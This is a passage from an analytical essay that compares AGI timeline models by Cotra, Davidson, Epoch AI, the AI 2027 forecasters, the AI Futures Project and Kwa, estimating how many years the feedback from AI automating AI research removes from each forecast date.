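The median moved ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043, but Davidson attributes only about six years to the speed-up from systems that come before AGI. He attributes another two to faster growth in spending on the largest run, and about five to the use of more compute for running finished systems. These add up to more than ten partly because his model also contains changes that delay the date. One is a harder milestone, AGI, which he assumed takes ten times as much effective compute to train as Cotra's transformative AI. He also made a smaller change that moves the date earlier, cutting from 10% to 4% the probability that AGI needs more compute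 than evolution used.

The two-year effect comes from investors. Davidson assumed that they would "wake up" to AI's potential once it could automate about 6% of tasks, and that spending would then grow much faster. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this growth to munitions spending in wartime. Davidson guessed that investors would wake up around 2034, but Alexander already considered that far too late in 2023. If they wake up earlier, AGI arrives sooner even if AI does no research.

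The five-year effect lowers the threshold without changing the pace of research. A model often performs better if it generates many answers and submits the best one. OpenAI found that choosing among 100 solutions helped with maths problems as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson expected developers to have enough compute to run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time they could train one. Using some of that compute to let a weaker model think longer could make the necessary training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller.

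Six years is therefore the best estimate of how much earlier feedback makes the date in Davidson's model, although it includes the effect of economic growth. In a comparison that changes only automation, the period from 20% to 100% of tasks shortens by a similar amount, seven years.

His results also show more years coming off the date when the baseline is later. The table compares his best-guess dates with Cotra's for three compute requirements, so the shifts again include the effects of his other changes.

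| Compute needed for AGI, in 2020 algorithms | Cotra's model | Davidson's model | Shift as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

The dates in the last row are 12 years apart, so either the shift or one of the dates must be wrong. Whichever is wrong, the shift in each row is between a fifth and a third of the wait from 2023.

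The saving depends heavily on when AI first becomes useful for research. If AGI takes a fixed amount of compute, then the less compute AI needs to do 20% of tasks, the sooner it reaches that level and the longer it can help with research before AGI. Davidson found that shortening the period between the two levels by two years delays AGI by about three years. If AI goes very suddenly from minor help to full automation, feedback should therefore save little time before AGI.

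Even with Davidson's wide gap, most of the acceleration comes late. In his simulations, the median doubling time for software is 2.9 years when full automation is a decade away. It falls to 2.4 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two left, and 0.2 years with one left. For most of the wait, a forecaster watching the pace of software progress would see little difference from a world without feedback.

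Alexander tried to remove the acceleration by changing the model's settings. It disappeared when he assumed that researchers working in parallel add very little, or that the tasks AI can't do delay everything else. It also disappeared with Davidson's "conservative" settings, even after Alexander returned those two assumptions to their normal values. He thought the values needed to remove the acceleration did not match what economists observe in other industries, but allowed that 100 million AI researchers might be an unusual case.

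### The same kind of model with faster growth

With Epoch AI's measured growth rates, Crox's rerun of Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most of the 13-year change from 2043 comes from growth that needs no feedback. In a simple baseline without feedback, growing 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP reaches Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP in about 2033.

That leaves about three years for feedback and every other difference between the two calculations, including Davidson's allowance for letting weaker models think longer. Feedback alone probably takes less than three years off the date here, about half of the six it took off when Davidson expected AGI in the 2040s. The reduction is smaller because the wait is shorter, so it isn't evidence of how useful AI is to researchers.

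Epoch AI later built a related model, GATE. AI Futures Project reports that GATE gives AGI in 2034 with its median inputs. GATE also takes its compute requirement from biological anchors and divides research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. It includes effects of AI on the wider economy that speed up AI progress. The 2034 date includes feedback, so measuring how many years feedback removes would require a run of GATE without automation. Subtracting 2034 from the 2053 that Davidson cites for Cotra's model would give 19 years, but this would count every difference in growth rates, spending and economic modelling as feedback.

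### The speed-up in the AI 2027 models

Lifland and Jurkovic used a much simpler form of feedback. They first estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace separated the AI of early 2025 from a superhuman coder. They then let algorithmic progress accelerate along the way. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. Both counted algorithms as half of all progress in 2024 and compute as the other half, so the overall pace is

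pace = (m + 1) / 2

where m is the speed-up of algorithmic progress and a pace of 1 is that of 2024. With m at 8.5, progress is 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

In the time-horizon model, the 80% horizon must grow from 15 minutes to ten working years, Lifland's median requirement. That takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months if each takes 4.5 months. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the total is 37 months. The forecasters added 4 months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than the public ones.

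The published dates below use median inputs and include the speed-up. The dates without the speed-up are calculated from the same inputs, starting in April 2025.

| Growth of the time horizon | With speed-up, as published | Without speed-up | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | January 2027 | July 2028 | 1.5 years |
| All doublings equal | September 2028 | August 2031 | 3 years |

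As a check, adding the speed-up back to this arithmetic gives December 2026 and July 2028, close to the published dates. The speed-up depends on how much of the distance AI has covered, so it cuts any wait roughly in half and takes more time off the slower curve.

Lifland and Jurkovic also expected growth in compute and human research to slow by half around 2028 and 2029 if no superhuman coder had arrived. This slowdown barely changes the first row, but in the second row, the date without the speed-up moves from 2031 to late 2034, so feedback takes six years off the date instead of three. The effect is larger because feedback brings the milestone forward to a time when companies are still expanding quickly.

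However, a programming error made the speed-up too strong. The forecasters meant the gain, m minus one, to grow exponentially, but their code made m itself grow exponentially. If m starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, it should be 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. They estimated that the error changed the median date by about nine months. In the arithmetic above, once the error is corrected, feedback cuts the wait by about a third instead of a half, which is 14 months on the steepening curve and 27 months on the exponential.

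The other AI 2027 model, which the forecasters call benchmarks and gaps, estimates when AI will reach a very high score on a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for each remaining step to a superhuman coder. In an online discussion of the forecast, one participant guessed that removing the speed-up would move Lifland's median from about the start of 2029 to about the start of 2031, then ran the code and got March 2031. The participant seems to have used benchmarks and gaps, because the starting date matches the December 2028 median of that model's April 2025 version.

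Feedback moves the date 27 months earlier in that run. If the programming error accounts for nine of those months, 18 remain. Another participant objected that some feedback may be hidden in other inputs, such as the forecasters' expectation that doubling times will shorten. If so, the run without the speed-up would still contain some feedback, and the difference between the runs would understate the effect of feedback. The forecasters say they expect shorter doublings because long tasks require few new skills, which would hold even if people did all the research.

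Lifland weakened the feedback in May 2025 by allowing for diminishing returns. In the revised models, each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress, so AI has to keep multiplying the effort to keep progress fast. This change alone moved the median by 13 months in the time-horizon model and by 8 months in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Those figures include any effect of diminishing returns on human research, so they don't measure only the reduction in time saved by feedback.

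### Weaker early feedback in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both AI 2027 models and describes research in more detail than they did. In the model, human programmers, AI programmers and compute for experiments produce research, which makes software more efficient and so raises effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster, which speeds up research further. AI Futures Project uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute is needed to reach an automated coder.

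The model includes a second skill, research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. It matters most after the automated coder arrives, when a company can write more experiments than it has the compute to run, so further gains depend on choosing better ones. The group's forecast of a very rapid final phase therefore depends largely on research taste, while the date of the automated coder depends more on coding and compute.

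With median inputs, the new model gives a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years after the January 2027 date of the time-horizon model. The group divides the delay roughly as follows:

| Change from the AI 2027 model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth of the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
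| Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The two years in the first row have two causes. The first is that the new model includes diminishing returns to software research. In the original model, AI that doubled the effectiveness of this research would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. The second is that AI systems between today's and a superhuman coder give much less help in the new model. The programming error explains about half of this second difference. The rest comes from the rule for filling in values between today's AI and a superhuman coder, which was more optimistic in the original model.

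The change in the last row also weakens feedback somewhat, because if experiments need compute, a company with a thousand times as many AI programmers still has to wait for its chips. So up to three of the five years may come from changes that make AI assistance less effective.

This is surprising because, in the earlier arithmetic, removing the speed-up from the old model entirely delays the January 2027 date by only a year and a half, so weakening it can't add two years on its own. The changes probably reinforce each other. Slower growth in compute and staff lengthens the wait, and losing a given speed-up adds more time to a longer wait. Diminishing returns also slow the research that people do.

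Both dates include feedback, so the five-year difference doesn't measure its effect. The breakdown does show how uncertain the early speed-up is. The same forecasters moved their date by about two years by reconsidering that speed-up, without any new measurement of how much AI helps.

### Freezing automation in Kwa's model

Kwa's model for METR has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and is simple enough to take the feedback out by hand. The first of its two equations, from the opening section, makes software efficiency S grow faster as compute C rises and as people have fewer tasks left to do. The second gives f, the share of research tasks that AI can automate:

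f = σ(v · (log(C · S) − log E½))

E½ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and σ is again the logistic function. The parameter v sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Across Kwa's range for v, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%.

Kwa assumes, as educated guesses, that in January 2026 AI could automate between a quarter and a half of research tasks and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. His note gives the median date for automating 99% of AI research as both mid-2032 and the end of 2032. The milestone is 99% because the automated share approaches 100% in this model but never reaches it.

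The automated share speeds up research in the first equation and measures what AI can do in the second. Freezing it in both would prevent the milestone from ever arriving, so a baseline has to freeze it only in the first. This baseline describes a world where AI systems become able to do nearly all research tasks but companies use them no more than they did in January 2026.

With every parameter in the middle of Kwa's range, and rapid growth in compute and staff lasting through 2029, the equations give 99% automation in August 2032, which agrees with his median. Holding f at 37.5% in the first equation moves the date to April 2033, so feedback brings it forward by only about eight months. Kwa did not publish either date; both are calculated from his inputs. Giving labour the highest returns in his ranges and setting β to its lowest value makes both dates earlier, but the gap between them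 is still only about ten months.

Feedback brings the date forward only slightly because human labour has little effect on research output in the first equation. When AI automates 99% of tasks, each remaining task gets about 60 times as much human labour as in January 2026. The middle value of α, the exponent on labour, is about 0.21, so this makes research only 2.4 times as productive. Over the same period, compute grows about 270-fold, which raises research output nearly fiftyfold. Diminishing returns then reduce the effect of both increases. Labour's small effect also explains Kwa's finding that the weight he gives to labour hardly changes his dates.

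Kwa deliberately made several conservative assumptions, including that AI never takes over all the work and never improves research by choosing experiments better than people do. Relaxing either would make feedback take more time off the date. He was less cautious in assuming that compute can make up for a shortage of researchers without limit. If it can't, progress without AI help would be slower than the April 2033 date implies, and feedback would again take more time off. Eight months is therefore probably too low, but it shows that a model can include rapid automation of research and still produce a date that depends mostly on compute.

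### Which comparisons are like for like

The corrected AI 2027 model and Kwa's differ mainly in how much a large supply of AI labour speeds up research. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, while nearly complete automation in Kwa's model contributes a factor of 2.4 before diminishing returns. Evidence is scarce because no company has yet had so much AI labour. Experiments need compute, which favours the lower figure, but companies with abundant AI labour could redesign their research to use less compute.

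The most reasonable estimate is that feedback takes about one to two years off baseline dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The three-year reduction comes from a speed-up that its own authors found too strong, and the six-year reduction in Davidson's model applies to a much later baseline date. In the table, an asterisk marks a figure calculated from published inputs.

| Comparison | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference | Like for like? |
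|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model and Davidson's | 2053 | 2043 | 10 years | No. Spending, use of compute and the milestone also differ |
| Davidson, from 20% to 100% of tasks | 12 years | 5 years | 7 years | Yes, but for an interval, and with economic growth included |
| Simple trend and Crox's rerun | 2033* | 2030 | 3 years* | No. The two calculations have different structures |
| GATE | – | 2034 | – | No matching baseline |
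| AI 2027, benchmarks and gaps | March 2031 | About the start of 2029 | 27 months | Yes, but the error adds about 9 months |
| AI 2027, steepening horizon, error corrected | July 2028* | May 2027* | 14 months* | Yes |
| AI 2027, exponential horizon, error corrected | August 2031* | May 2029* | 27 months* | Yes |
| AI 2027 and AI Futures Model | – | January 2027 and December 2031 | 5 years | No. Both dates include feedback |
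| Kwa's model, automated share frozen | April 2033* | August 2032* | 8 months* | Yes |
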